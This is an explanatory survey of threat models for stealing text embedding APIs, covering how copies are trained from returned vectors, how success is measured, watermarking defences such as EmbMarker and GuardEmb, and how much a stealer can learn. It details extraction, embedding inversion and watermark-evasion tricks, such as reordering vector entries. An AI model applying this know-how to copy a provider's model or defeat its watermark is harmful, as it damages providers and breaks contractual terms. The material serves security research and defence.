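# Threat models for stealing embedding APIs

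## What an embedding API returns and how it can be copied

An embedding API is a paid online service that converts text, from a single sentence to a whole document, into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. OpenAI, Google and Cohere sell such services, which research papers call Embedding-as-a-Service (EaaS). The provider keeps its model on its own servers, but customers receive the vectors, and anyone who collects enough pairs of text and vector can train a second model to produce much the same vectors.

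Copying a model through its API is called model extraction, model stealing or imitation. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) defines model stealing broadly, as an attack on a model's confidentiality that either approximates its behaviour or uncovers its architecture, training settings or weights. With embedding APIs the worry is mostly about behaviour, since a stealer who can reproduce the vectors can sell them. Whether a defence works depends on what the stealer wants, knows and can do, and a threat model is a written statement of all three.

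### Vectors, lengths and angles

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, the company's smaller current model returns a vector of 1,536 numbers per text by default, and its larger one returns 3,072. The guide's sample response begins −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.00005. People can't interpret these numbers individually, but customers can use them by comparing one vector with another.

Two numbers per text are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose a toy model gives these vectors:

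- "The soup was cold": (0.6, 0.8)
- "My dinner arrived lukewarm": (0.8, 0.6)
- "The train leaves at noon": (0.8, −0.6)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the soup that is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the other two also have length 1. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so that only their direction carries information. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

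$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The value ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The soup and the dinner score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the soup and the train score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

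For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity. The squared distance is therefore 0.08 between the soup and the dinner, and 2 between the soup and the train. As OpenAI's guide notes, ranking texts by cosine similarity or by distance gives the same order. This relation also matters for training a copy.

Search is the most obvious use. The customer embeds every document once and stores the vectors, then embeds each incoming query and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. OpenAI's guide searches a collection of Amazon food reviews for "delicious beans". OpenAI's launch post for the service, *Introducing text and code embeddings*, describes an astroparticle physics laboratory at JetBrains Research that searches astronomers' reports for events such as "crab pulsar bursts".

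To classify reviews, a customer can embed the words "positive" and "negative" and assign each review to whichever is nearer, or feed the vectors into an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Text comparison examples* explains that recommendation works much like search, except that it starts from an item already in the collection. For example, a news site can list the articles nearest to the one a reader has open.

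All of these uses depend on the positions of the vectors relative to one another, which two quite different models can share. Cohere's *Embed 5*, announced in September 2026, comes in a Pro version and a cheaper Fast version that share an embedding space, so a customer can embed documents with Pro and queries with Fast without redoing the stored vectors. An attacker copying an embedding model tries to achieve the kind of compatibility that Cohere built in deliberately, but with only outside access to the model.

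### Training a copy

The stealer usually starts with black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs, with no view of the model's weights, structure or training data. Any paying customer has this much. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, breaks the extraction of an embedding model into three steps:

1. Send the API a collection of texts, which the watermark literature calls the copy dataset.
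2. Store the vector that comes back for each text.
3. Train a model that takes the texts as input and produces the stored vectors as output.

The texts need no labels, because the vectors the API returns serve as the labels. The copy can also have a different architecture from the original. In *Are You Copying My Model?*, Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) trained copies on vectors from an OpenAI embedding model. The copies consisted of BERT, an older and freely available language model, with a small two-layer network on top. If the copy's internal vectors have a different number of entries from the API's, an extra layer can convert them. This is knowledge distillation, the standard technique of training a small model on a large model's outputs, but done without permission.

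Peng and colleagues write the training objective as a mean squared error:

$$\Theta_a^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_c}\, \lVert g(x;\Theta_a) - \mathbf{e}_p^{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is one text, $D_c$ is the copy dataset, and $\mathbf{e}_p^{x}$ is the provided embedding, the vector that the API returned for $x$. $\Theta_a$ is the set of adjustable weights in the copy, and $g(x;\Theta_a)$ is the vector that the copy computes for $x$ with those weights. The double bars with the two small 2s give the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the texts, and "arg min" means the weights that minimize this average, which are marked with a star.

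In the toy example, the API returned (0.6, 0.8) for the soup sentence. If the untrained copy produces (1, 0), the squared error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training adjusts the copy's weights slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process on other texts before using this sentence again. Once the copy produces (0.7, 0.7), the error on this sentence is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that the stealer minimises squared error. Shetty writes the objective more generally, allowing any measure of distance. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) describes training that maximises the average cosine similarity between the copy's vectors and the API's. When both sets of vectors have length 1, this is equivalent to minimising the squared error, because the squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2cos.

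*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) departs further from plain squared error, using a contrastive objective to copy image encoders, the models that turn pictures into vectors. This objective pulls the copy's vector for an image towards the original's vector for the same image and pushes it away from the vectors of other images. In one test, a classifier built on a copy trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.714, against 0.457 for one built on a copy trained with squared error. Testing a defence only against squared-error copies therefore misses other copies that a competent stealer might train.

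Sha and colleagues also found that an attacker can copy a model more closely from its embeddings than from predicted labels. They stole an image encoder through its vectors and a classifier built on that encoder through its predicted labels, then scored each copy by how often its predictions agreed with the original's. When the query images came from the original's own training set, CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), agreement was 0.785 through vectors and 0.712 through labels. With unrelated photographs of house numbers, it was 0.507 through vectors and only 0.192 through labels. Even an unrelated image's vector is useful for training the copy because it places the image relative to everything else the model can represent, while a label gives only one choice from a short list.

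For text, the most direct evidence comes from Tamber and colleagues, who copied the flagship embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere through the live paid services for under 300 US dollars. On BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, Cohere's model averaged 52.8 on a 100-point scale of ranking quality, and their smaller copy averaged 45.9. The average rose to 51.5 when the copy embedded only the queries and Cohere's model embedded the documents, so the copy's query vectors worked nearly as well as the original's for searching the original's document vectors. The equivalent copy of OpenAI's model did worse, averaging 43.5 against the original's 52.5, or 45.6 when it embedded only the queries. A customer who cares about the last few points of search quality would notice the difference, but the copies are close enough to the originals to worry a provider.

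### From stolen image encoders to a text watermark

Model extraction is older than embedding APIs. Shetty traces it to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who extracted models behind commercial classification services in 2016. Those attacks, and most that followed, targeted models that return a label or a set of probabilities.

In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) presented their method as the first attack on encoders pre-trained without labels. They tested it on image encoders from Google and OpenAI and on one that Clarifai sold as a paid API. They reasoned that if the copy and the original give similar vectors for any input, classifiers built on them should have similar accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the copy will be used for. They also got more training out of each query. An encoder of this kind gives nearly the same vector for a picture and for a flipped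 or recoloured version of it, so the attacker can query the original picture once and reuse the answer as the training target for its altered versions. When they copied OpenAI's CLIP encoder, classifiers built on the copy kept at least 93% of the accuracy of those built on the original. Sha and colleagues published their contrastive attack in the same year.

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that degrade the vectors before the API returns them. Rounding the numbers did not weaken the copy. Setting all but the largest entries to zero did, as did adding carefully chosen noise, but both also made the service worse for honest customers. This is a problem for providers because the same properties that make the vectors useful to customers also make them useful for training a copy.

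Watermarking is meant to let a provider prove theft after it has happened. A watermark here is a hidden, deliberate change to some or all of the returned vectors. The target in the copy's training objective is $\mathbf{e}_p^{x}$, the vector the API returned, so if the provider has altered that vector in a consistent way, a copy that fits its training data well also reproduces the alteration. When a rival service later appears, the provider can query it like any other customer and look for the same alteration in the vectors it returns.

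Peng and colleagues built the first such scheme for text embedding APIs in 2023, as far as they knew, and named it EmbMarker. The provider keeps a secret list of moderately common words and a secret target vector. When a customer's text contains a word from the list, the provider moves the returned vector part of the way towards the target. To check a suspect service, the provider sends it some texts made of secret words and some without them, then uses a statistical test to compare how close the two sets of returned vectors are to the target. Older watermarks did not suit embedding APIs because some hide a pattern in a model's weights, which a rival service does not publish, and others rely on odd labels for special inputs, which an embedding API does not return.

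Evidence for the threat came a little later than the defence. To show that embedding services are vulnerable to extraction, Peng and colleagues cited an attack by Liu and colleagues on image encoders. Liu and colleagues used EaaS to mean "Encoder as a Service". Other researchers stole text embedding models in 2023, but with full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training data, as Tamber and colleagues point out. Tamber and colleagues' attack on live services did not rely on that knowledge.

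### The threat model and its three parts

A threat model for extraction describes the stealer's objective, knowledge and capability. Peng and colleagues took these three parts from Franziska Boenisch's 2021 review of model watermarking and specified each as follows.

| Part | What Peng and colleagues assume |
|---|---|
| Objective | Steal the provider's model and offer a similar service at a lower price |
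| Knowledge | The stealer has a copy dataset, but does not know the model's structure, training data or algorithms |
| Capability | The stealer can afford to keep querying the API, can train a model on the answers and run a service on it, and may use "several strategies" to evade the provider's check |

The check is possible only because the stealer's objective is to open a public service, which the provider can query. The provider could not test a copy that was used privately. The knowledge assumption places the stealer outside the provider's systems. On capability, Peng and colleagues allow the stealer many queries but are vague about ways to evade detection. Only their experiments show which evasion strategies they tried.

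Attack papers specify the same parts of the threat model as defence papers, but with a different emphasis. Liu and colleagues include using few queries among the attacker's goals, whereas Peng and colleagues, who propose a defence, assume the stealer has enough budget. Both choices make sense, because an attack looks more alarming if it needs few queries, and a defence is more convincing if it works even when the thief can afford many.

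Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction explicitly stated a threat model. For the rest, they had to infer the assumptions from the experiments. Some of the papers that did state a threat model never tested it.

Work on embedding watermarks has largely adopted the 2023 threat model. Shetty presents it as "Following Peng et al. (2023)" and keeps its three parts, adding that the attacker uses the API as a normal customer and actively tries to weaken or remove the watermark. *RegionMarker* (2025) and *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) reduce the model to a few sentences, in which an attacker queries the service, trains a cheaper model on the vectors and opens a competing service. Both also require the watermark to survive removal attempts. New schemes now compete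 on this requirement, which was the vaguest part of the original threat model.

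## What the stealer wants and how success is measured

A stealer may copy an embedding model to sell a cheaper rival service, as Peng and colleagues assume, or for other reasons. The reason determines how closely the copy must match the original and whether the provider ever gets a chance to test it for a watermark.

### Reasons to make a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides model extraction into theft and reconnaissance. Thieves want the economic value of a model that somebody else paid to design and train. Attackers on reconnaissance want a copy they can study locally to prepare attacks on the original.

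The most straightforward reason to steal an embedding model is to sell a rival service. The thief's vectors have to work well for search and classification, but they don't have to match the provider's exactly, because new customers have no stored vectors to stay compatible with. Winning over the provider's existing customers without making them re-embed their documents is harder, because the vectors do have to match.

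A stealer may also want the copy only for private use. Tamber and colleagues mention saving on fees, keeping confidential texts away from an outside company, getting answers faster, and fine-tuning the model for a special purpose. For example, a law firm could embed its clients' files on its own machines.

Other stealers already hold an index, a store of document vectors they made with the provider's API. They have to send every new query through the same API, because another model's vectors can't be meaningfully compared with the stored ones. A copy that embeds only the queries ends this dependence. In this case the copy must match the provider's vectors, because the search compares its query vectors directly with the stored document vectors.

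In the reconnaissance case, the attacker steals an embedding model to manipulate search rankings. An attacker with a copy of a search engine's embedding model can compute how each change to a passage moves its vector, and keep editing until the passage ranks near the top for a chosen query. The attacker then publishes the passage and hopes it ranks just as high under the original model.

Finally, a stealer can query several providers and train one model on all of their vectors, hoping it will be better than a copy of any single provider's model. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists many of the same motives for stealing language models that write text, and adds the privacy motive of inferring whether particular sensitive data was used in training.

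### Attacks that don't produce a copy

Some attacks use the same API, or a system built on it, for purposes other than extraction. A watermark for catching copies does nothing against them.

A related attack recovers texts from their vectors. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) considers an attacker who has obtained stored vectors, perhaps from a leaked database. The attacker collects pairs of text and vector, as a stealer would, but trains a model to produce the text from the vector. A second model then embeds the guessed text, compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the guess, up to five times. On texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's smaller current model, this recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. The attack harms whoever wrote or stored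 the text, but does not copy the provider's model.

Another aim is to find out which embedding model a search service or chatbot uses. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, send the service queries and pool the passages that come back. They then search this pool with each candidate model and look for the one whose results match the service's. If the service shows only a written answer, they craft queries that should produce a recognisable result under only one model. Across 53 models, they identified the right one every time from full rankings, in 94.3% of attempts from the top three results without their order, and in 92.5% from written answers alone. A customer could use this to check that a supplier runs the model it advertises, and an attacker who wants to manipulate rankings could use it to decide which API to copy.

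A third kind of attack recovers part of a model's weights. According to Tamber and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others used carefully chosen queries in 2024 to extract one layer of production language models and determine the internal width of models at OpenAI. Those researchers saw no immediate practical use for this. A single layer can't turn text into vectors on its own, so it wouldn't help a would-be rival much.

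### What counts as a successful copy

Jagielski and colleagues define four levels of success, listed below from strictest to loosest. They write $O$ for the original model, $\hat{O}$ for the copy and $x$ for an input.

- Exact extraction: the copy has the same architecture and the same weights as the original.
- Functional equivalence: $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input.
- Fidelity: the copy agrees with the original on inputs of some chosen kind.
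- Task accuracy: the copy gives correct answers, whether or not the original does.

Exact extraction is impossible for an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. In a common type of neural network, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all those leading out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. Many different sets of weights therefore produce the same outputs, and the attacker can't tell them apart with any number of queries.

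Fidelity is the probability

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the chosen distribution of inputs and $S$ is a test of whether two outputs agree. Jagielski and colleagues worked with classifiers, so their $S$ simply checks whether both models pick the same label, and they left other choices to later work. Embeddings have no labels. The natural substitute is the average cosine similarity between the copy's vector and the API's vector for the same text.

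This substitute can mislead. Take the soup and dinner sentences from the toy model, with vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and suppose a copy returns both turned by 90 degrees, as (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two sentences is still 0.96, so a customer who uses only the copy would notice no difference. But the copy's soup vector has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original's soup vector, so the copy is useless by the vector-matching measure. It is indeed useless for searching an existing index, but it would work perfectly for a rival service. A stealer who starts from zero cares about the positions of the vectors relative to one another, which one can measure by how often the copy and the original find the same nearest neighbours.

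Fidelity and task accuracy also conflict when the original makes a mistake. If the original ranks an irrelevant document first, a faithful copy should do the same, whereas a copy built for accuracy should not. A seller would presumably prefer to avoid the mistake, but someone crafting passages to fool the original needs the copy to reproduce it.

For that last purpose, researchers measure transferability, which Oliynyk and colleagues define for classifiers as the share of inputs crafted to fool the copy that also fool the original. The embedding counterpart would be the share of manipulated passages that rank as high under the API's model as under the copy. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because larger manipulations transfer more easily, and the maximum size ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 image papers that Oliynyk and colleagues checked.

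Jagielski and colleagues tested how high fidelity can go when the stealer trains a copy in the ordinary way, using a small classifier of clothing photographs. Their simulated attacker was unrealistically strong because it had the original's exact training data and training settings. The copy still agreed with the original on only 93.4% of ordinary test images, or 93.7% when it also started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order. On images of random noise, agreement was 60.2% and 65.7%, respectively. The copies differed because training involves chance, and the original's answers don't fully determine what a copy learns from them. The percentages won't carry over to embeddings, where two vectors can be close without being equal, but the reason for the disagreement should, which suggests that copies will differ most from the original on unusual texts. The same researchers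 also recovered a functionally equivalent model by computing the weights directly, but only for networks with a single hidden layer and very precise outputs, a setting far from that of a commercial embedding model.

### Copies that embed queries, passages or both

Tamber and colleagues measured task performance in a way that separates some of the stealer's objectives. Search requires embedding both the queries and the stored passages. They let the copy embed only the queries, only the passages, or both, and used the API for the rest. The queries-only setting corresponds to searching an existing index with the copy, while embedding both corresponds to running a rival service or a private replacement.

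Their score is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which grades the first ten results of a search:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the result in place $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ordering. The logarithm makes lower places count for less. If only one passage is relevant, the search scores 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third, and 0 when eleventh or later. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. The table gives the average scores over the BEIR search benchmarks for the larger copies, which started from BERT-large, a version of BERT with 340 million weights.

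| What the copy embeds | Copying Cohere's model | Copying OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the API embeds everything) | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Queries only | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Passages only | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Both | 47.1 | 46.7 |

A full copy keeps about 89% of the original's score for both Cohere's and OpenAI's models, but the results differ a lot when the copy embeds only the queries or only the passages. For Cohere's model, nearly all of the loss comes from the copy's passage embeddings, while for OpenAI's model it is better to have the copy embed the passages than the queries. Tamber and colleagues explain that mixing generally beats a full copy because the copy's errors on the two sides can't compound when the API embeds one of them. It is less clear why the better mix differs between the two companies.

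Results also vary widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On FEVER, where the task is to find evidence for or against a factual claim, the copy of Cohere's model scored 87.8 with queries only and 70.7 with both, against 89.0 for the API. On searches over the same collection of web passages that supplied the training texts, the full copy scored 71.8 and Cohere's own model 71.1. Task scores can't distinguish a copy that imitates the original closely from one that makes different mistakes but does equally well, and someone planning a ranking attack would need to know which they had.

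These results date from 2024, and Cohere has since released newer models. The copies were built on BERT, which was already old then, and Tamber and colleagues expect that copies built on more recent language models might come closer to the originals. The scores are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a stealer can achieve.

In a further experiment, they joined the vectors from OpenAI and Cohere end to end and trained one BERT-large copy on the combined vectors. Over six search benchmarks, the combined copy averaged 57.7, against 56.7 for the copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for the copy of OpenAI's. It still averaged less than Cohere's API (59.1) and OpenAI's (60.2), and beat both on only one benchmark. Using the joined vectors directly, without training a copy, averaged 62.6. These results give a stealer some reason to hope that combining providers could produce a better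 model than either provider's, but this copy was not better.

### Which copies a provider can test

Peng and colleagues' check works only on a copy that the provider can query. If a firm runs the copy on its own servers for its own staff, the provider probably never learns that the copy exists, even if the watermark is intact in the copy's weights.

The copy that searches an existing index is an intermediate case. If it sits behind a public search page, outsiders can send queries but get back documents rather than vectors, so they can't run a test that measures distance to a target vector. Garra and colleagues' results suggest that rankings alone reveal a good deal about the model behind them. But their method compares a service with known candidate models, and a copy whose search results differ from the original's might not match any of them. An attacker who manipulates rankings exposes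 even less, since the copy stays private and only the finished passages appear in public.

Even a public embedding service built on a stolen copy may return vectors that can't be compared directly with the provider's. When their copies embedded both the queries and the documents, Tamber and colleagues preferred the copies' shorter internal vectors, which worked about as well for search. For OpenAI's model, these had 1,024 numbers instead of 3,072. Because the lengths differ, a provider would need a check that allows for the change.

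A claim that a watermark "protects against model extraction" is therefore too broad unless it names the stealer's objective. Such a scheme only offers a way to catch people who sell or give away the copy's vectors. That may well be the most expensive kind of theft for the provider, but stealers can have other objectives.

### Contracts and the word "stealing"

Distillation is theft only when it is done without permission, which for a paying customer depends on the provider's terms. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a distillation method can be used for stealing if it needs only the large model's outputs and trains the small model afterwards.

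The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks" and, in a separate clause, to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Under an exception to the second ban, customers may train models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data" (embeddings are a listed example), as long as they don't distribute these models or offer them commercially to third parties. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in force since January 1, 2026, so the wording may have changed.

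As of April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* banned developing competing models and attempting to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services". Neither clause made an exception for private models. A later summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, also lists both bans.

Some of this copying is arguably legitimate. The customer has paid for the vectors and, under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, owns them. OpenAI also allows customers to train a private embedding model on its outputs, which is close to the private use described above. It's unclear when training such a model counts as forbidden "model extraction", because the agreement doesn't define extraction and the exception applies only to the ban on competing models. On the most permissive reading, OpenAI's customers are allowed to make most of the private copies that a watermark can't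 help detect.

The case is much weaker for a rival service. A customer who owns the vectors is still bound by the other promises in the same contract, and a competitor who undercuts the provider is using the provider's investment against it. Tamber and colleagues, who copied models themselves, accept that companies have a legitimate interest in profiting from their models. They told OpenAI and Cohere their results more than a month before publication and did not release the copies.

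Peng and colleagues describe their watermark as copyright protection, but Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects machine learning models as trade secrets, and that a model loses this protection once it leaks. If so, a provider that finds its watermark in a rival's vectors may have to rely mostly on its contract. The provider can enforce the contract against a customer who accepted the terms, but a rival who trained on vectors someone else collected may never have accepted them, and the provider would then need some other legal ground.

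## What the stealer knows about the model and its watermark

A stealer with black-box access can't see inside the model, but can often work out part of what is there from public documents, and can also read published watermarking papers. Peng and colleagues assume a stealer who is "unaware of the model structure, training data, and algorithms" behind the service. A stealer may know some of these but not others, and it isn't clear whether "algorithms" includes the watermark.

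### Structure, training data and algorithm

A model's structure consists of its type of network, its number of layers, its width, and its tokenizer, which splits text into the word pieces, or tokens, that the network reads. Developers often build an embedding model by further training an existing language model, called the backbone. If the backbone is public and the stealer guesses which one it is, the stealer can start the copy from the same weights.

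The training data are the texts the provider trained the model on. The algorithm includes how the provider trained on them, any instruction the service adds to a customer's text before embedding it, and anything the service does to the vector afterwards.

Hiding the training data seems to protect a model very little. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied language models that the victim had fine-tuned for particular tasks, without using any of the real training data. Even random sequences of words worked as queries when adapted to each task. However, the victim and the attacker both started from a large public model such as BERT, so the experiment supports a threat model in which the stealer lacks the data but has a good idea of the model's structure. The stolen models also produced task answers rather than embeddings.

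Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, stole text embedding models with as few as one query for every 40 of the victim's training examples. According to Tamber and colleagues, the stealer already knew the training data and the architecture, which was that of a public model (TinyBERT, BERT-base or RoBERTa-large). *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the same stealer as slightly less well informed. In its account, the API might reveal the architecture family and possibly the training datasets, and the stealer can train on sentences from any open collection. On either account, the low query count applies to a well-informed stealer, and someone copying a commercial model might need more queries.

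A stealer's knowledge of the model's structure is probably a greater threat to the provider's business than to its watermark, because a copy that fits the returned vectors more closely should also fit the watermark's alterations to them more closely.

### Clues in public documentation

Before copying the two commercial models, Tamber and colleagues read what Cohere and OpenAI had published about them.

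| | Cohere, embed-english-v3.0 | OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 512 | 8,192 |
| Customer states whether a text is a query or a document | Yes | No |

Cohere had also publicly shared its tokenizer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the tokenizer uses software called BertTokenizer. The 512-token limit fits BERT too, and 1,024 numbers per vector is the width of BERT-large. Tamber and colleagues concluded that Cohere's model was probably a variant of BERT-large. No single clue proves this, since a different network could use a BERT-style tokenizer or return 1,024 numbers, but together they make a good case.

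OpenAI's model is unlikely to be an ordinary BERT, because it accepts much longer texts and returns much longer vectors than BERT does. It could be a text-generating large language model, the encoder half of a T5 model, or a BERT adapted to long inputs, among other possibilities.

The query-or-document setting is a clue about the algorithm. Tamber and colleagues assumed that Cohere's model receives a different prompt for each. They couldn't see these prompts, so they put "Query: " or "Document: " in front of the texts they gave their copy. The copy's good results suggest that a stealer doesn't need the exact wording.

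Companies are advised to choose a backbone model that outsiders can't easily guess and to avoid publishing details about it without a reason. They can't hide everything, though. Customers who pay by the token have a use for the tokenizer and need to know the maximum input length, and they can find the embedding's dimension by counting the numbers in the returned vector.

### Why Cohere's model was easier to copy

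Tamber and colleagues then trained copies on random samples of different sizes. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on two sets of test queries for copies that started from BERT-base (110 million weights) and embedded both queries and passages. The passages, like the training texts, came from MS MARCO, a collection of web text.

| Texts used to train the copy | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
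|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Score of the original | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The copy of Cohere's model trained on 100,000 texts was better than the copy of OpenAI's model trained on 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that this is because Cohere's model and the copies all started from BERT. This is plausible because a copy that begins near the original's starting point should have less to learn.

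But the comparison involves only two originals, and they differ in other ways, including the length of their vectors. A BERT-base copy computes 768 numbers and maps them linearly to the original's length, so its output can vary in only about 768 independent directions. That is most of the directions in Cohere's vectors and a quarter of those in OpenAI's. This difference may matter less than those fractions suggest, since OpenAI trained its model so that customers can cut off the end of a vector and lose only some quality. Training data is another possible cause. If Cohere trained on texts more like MS MARCO than OpenAI did, a test on MS MARCO would favour the copy of Cohere's model. OpenAI's model may also be bigger and harder for a small network to imitate.

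The advantage also depends on the test. On the broader BEIR benchmarks, full copies built on BERT-base kept 87% of Cohere's score and 83% of OpenAI's. Copies built on BERT-large showed no such gap. If a shared backbone helps the stealer, a larger copy seems able to compensate for not having one, at least by this measure.

To test whether a matching backbone makes an embedding model easier to copy, someone could train two models that differ only in their backbone, then copy each into both backbones. If the match matters, each model should be easier to copy into its own backbone. Tamber and colleagues started all their copies from BERT, so their results can't show whether a model was easy to copy because its backbone matched or because it would be easy to copy into any backbone. Until this is tested, someone writing a threat model can assume that the stealer guesses the backbone correctly,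 since that assumption has little downside.

### Identifying a model from its behaviour

A stealer may also learn about the model from sources other than its documentation. In 2022, Liu and colleagues listed attacks that uncover an encoder's architecture as future work. Some later researchers have asked the narrower question of which model from a list of known candidates a service is using.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a way to identify the encoder behind a service. The attacker picks a vector and searches for inputs that a candidate encoder places close to it. These inputs should land near the vector only under that encoder. The attacker then submits them to the service and checks whether it behaves as it would if its encoder had produced the chosen vector. The attacker needs only API access to the candidate encoders.

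Raelijohn and colleagues worked with even less. Their attacker queries a search service and sees which documents come back, without their order, their scores or any vectors. The document collection has to be public, so that the attacker can run the same query through each candidate model and compare the results with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

$S_v$ is the set of documents the service returned, and $S_c$ is the set the candidate returned. $J$ is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has three documents and they share two, then $J = 2/4 = 0.5$. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out, because the same model would have returned the same documents. The attacker keeps sending queries until one candidate remains.

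The researchers tested this with 13 open models, each taking a turn as the hidden one. When the service returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions could each tell all the models apart, and with five documents 4,547 could. The researchers also wrote 33 strange inputs, made up of 11 random strings, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself, and each of them could tell all the models apart. After a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, was added, 27 of the 33 still worked when the service returned three documents.

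A service can defend itself by returning only documents whose cosine similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 made all 33 strange inputs useless. The threshold did not harm search results with one of the larger models, but with another, LaBSE, the share of relevant passages among the first thousand results fell from 54% to 15%.

The main limit for extraction is that the true model has to be on the list of candidates. A stealer who pays OpenAI for vectors already knows whose model it is and wants to know what it was built from. Comparing it with public backbones wouldn't reveal this. Further training changes which documents a model retrieves, so the test would eliminate the right backbone along with the wrong ones. Garra and colleagues' method has the same limit. These attacks matter more to a small provider that resells an open model under its own name, since a customer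 who discovers this can download the original instead of stealing it.

### Four levels of knowledge about the watermark

A stealer can know a great deal about the model and nothing about its watermark, or the reverse, so a threat model should specify the two separately. There are roughly four possibilities for the watermark:

- The stealer is unaware of it, and trains on the vectors as they arrive.
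- The stealer suspects that there is one but doesn't know how it works, and tries general treatments such as rounding the numbers or adding noise.
- The stealer knows the method but not the provider's secret, and can design an attack against that method.
- The stealer knows the secret, and can aim directly at the alteration.

It's hard to justify assuming that the stealer is unaware of watermarking, because anyone able to train a copy can also find Peng and colleagues' paper, which comes with code.

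*GuardEmb* (Wang and Cheng, 2024) assumes a suspicious stealer who has no access to the "specific watermarking techniques" but can look for a watermark and try to get around it. The scheme uses one neural network to alter the vectors of texts that contain certain words, and trains a second network, the verifier, to recognise the alteration.

Wang and Cheng assume that the attacker doesn't know the specifics of the watermark, so in one test the attacker adds random noise to every vector. On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, noise with a variance of 0.02 lowered the share of watermarked vectors that the verifier caught from 0.705 to 0.676. It also lowered the stealer's classification accuracy by two percentage points. Random noise is therefore a poor attack on GuardEmb, but a stealer who had read the paper would have little reason to choose it. They could use the published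 code to train their own watermarking network and verifier, and study what the alterations have in common.

Wang and Cheng acknowledge that attackers may refine their strategies if the existence or method of the watermark becomes widely known, which would make GuardEmb less effective. Their example is a stealer who moves the last number of every vector to the front. The cosine similarities between the vectors stay the same, so customers notice nothing, but the verifier fails because it depends on the original order of the numbers. The stealer can do this without knowing the secret words or the verifier's weights. Wang and Cheng recommend testing GuardEmb against attackers who know more about the watermarking process, which seems right, since their paper makes such attackers possible.

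### Keeping the key secret, not the method

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Too many people learn how a system works for the method to stay secret, and the method is hard to replace. A key is easier to keep secret because it is small and few people need it, and its owner can change it.

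In EmbMarker, Peng and colleagues' scheme, the key consists of the secret words (they used 20) and the target vector. Everything else about the scheme is public. A provider could choose not to disclose which scheme it uses, but few schemes have been published, so a stealer could prepare for all of them.

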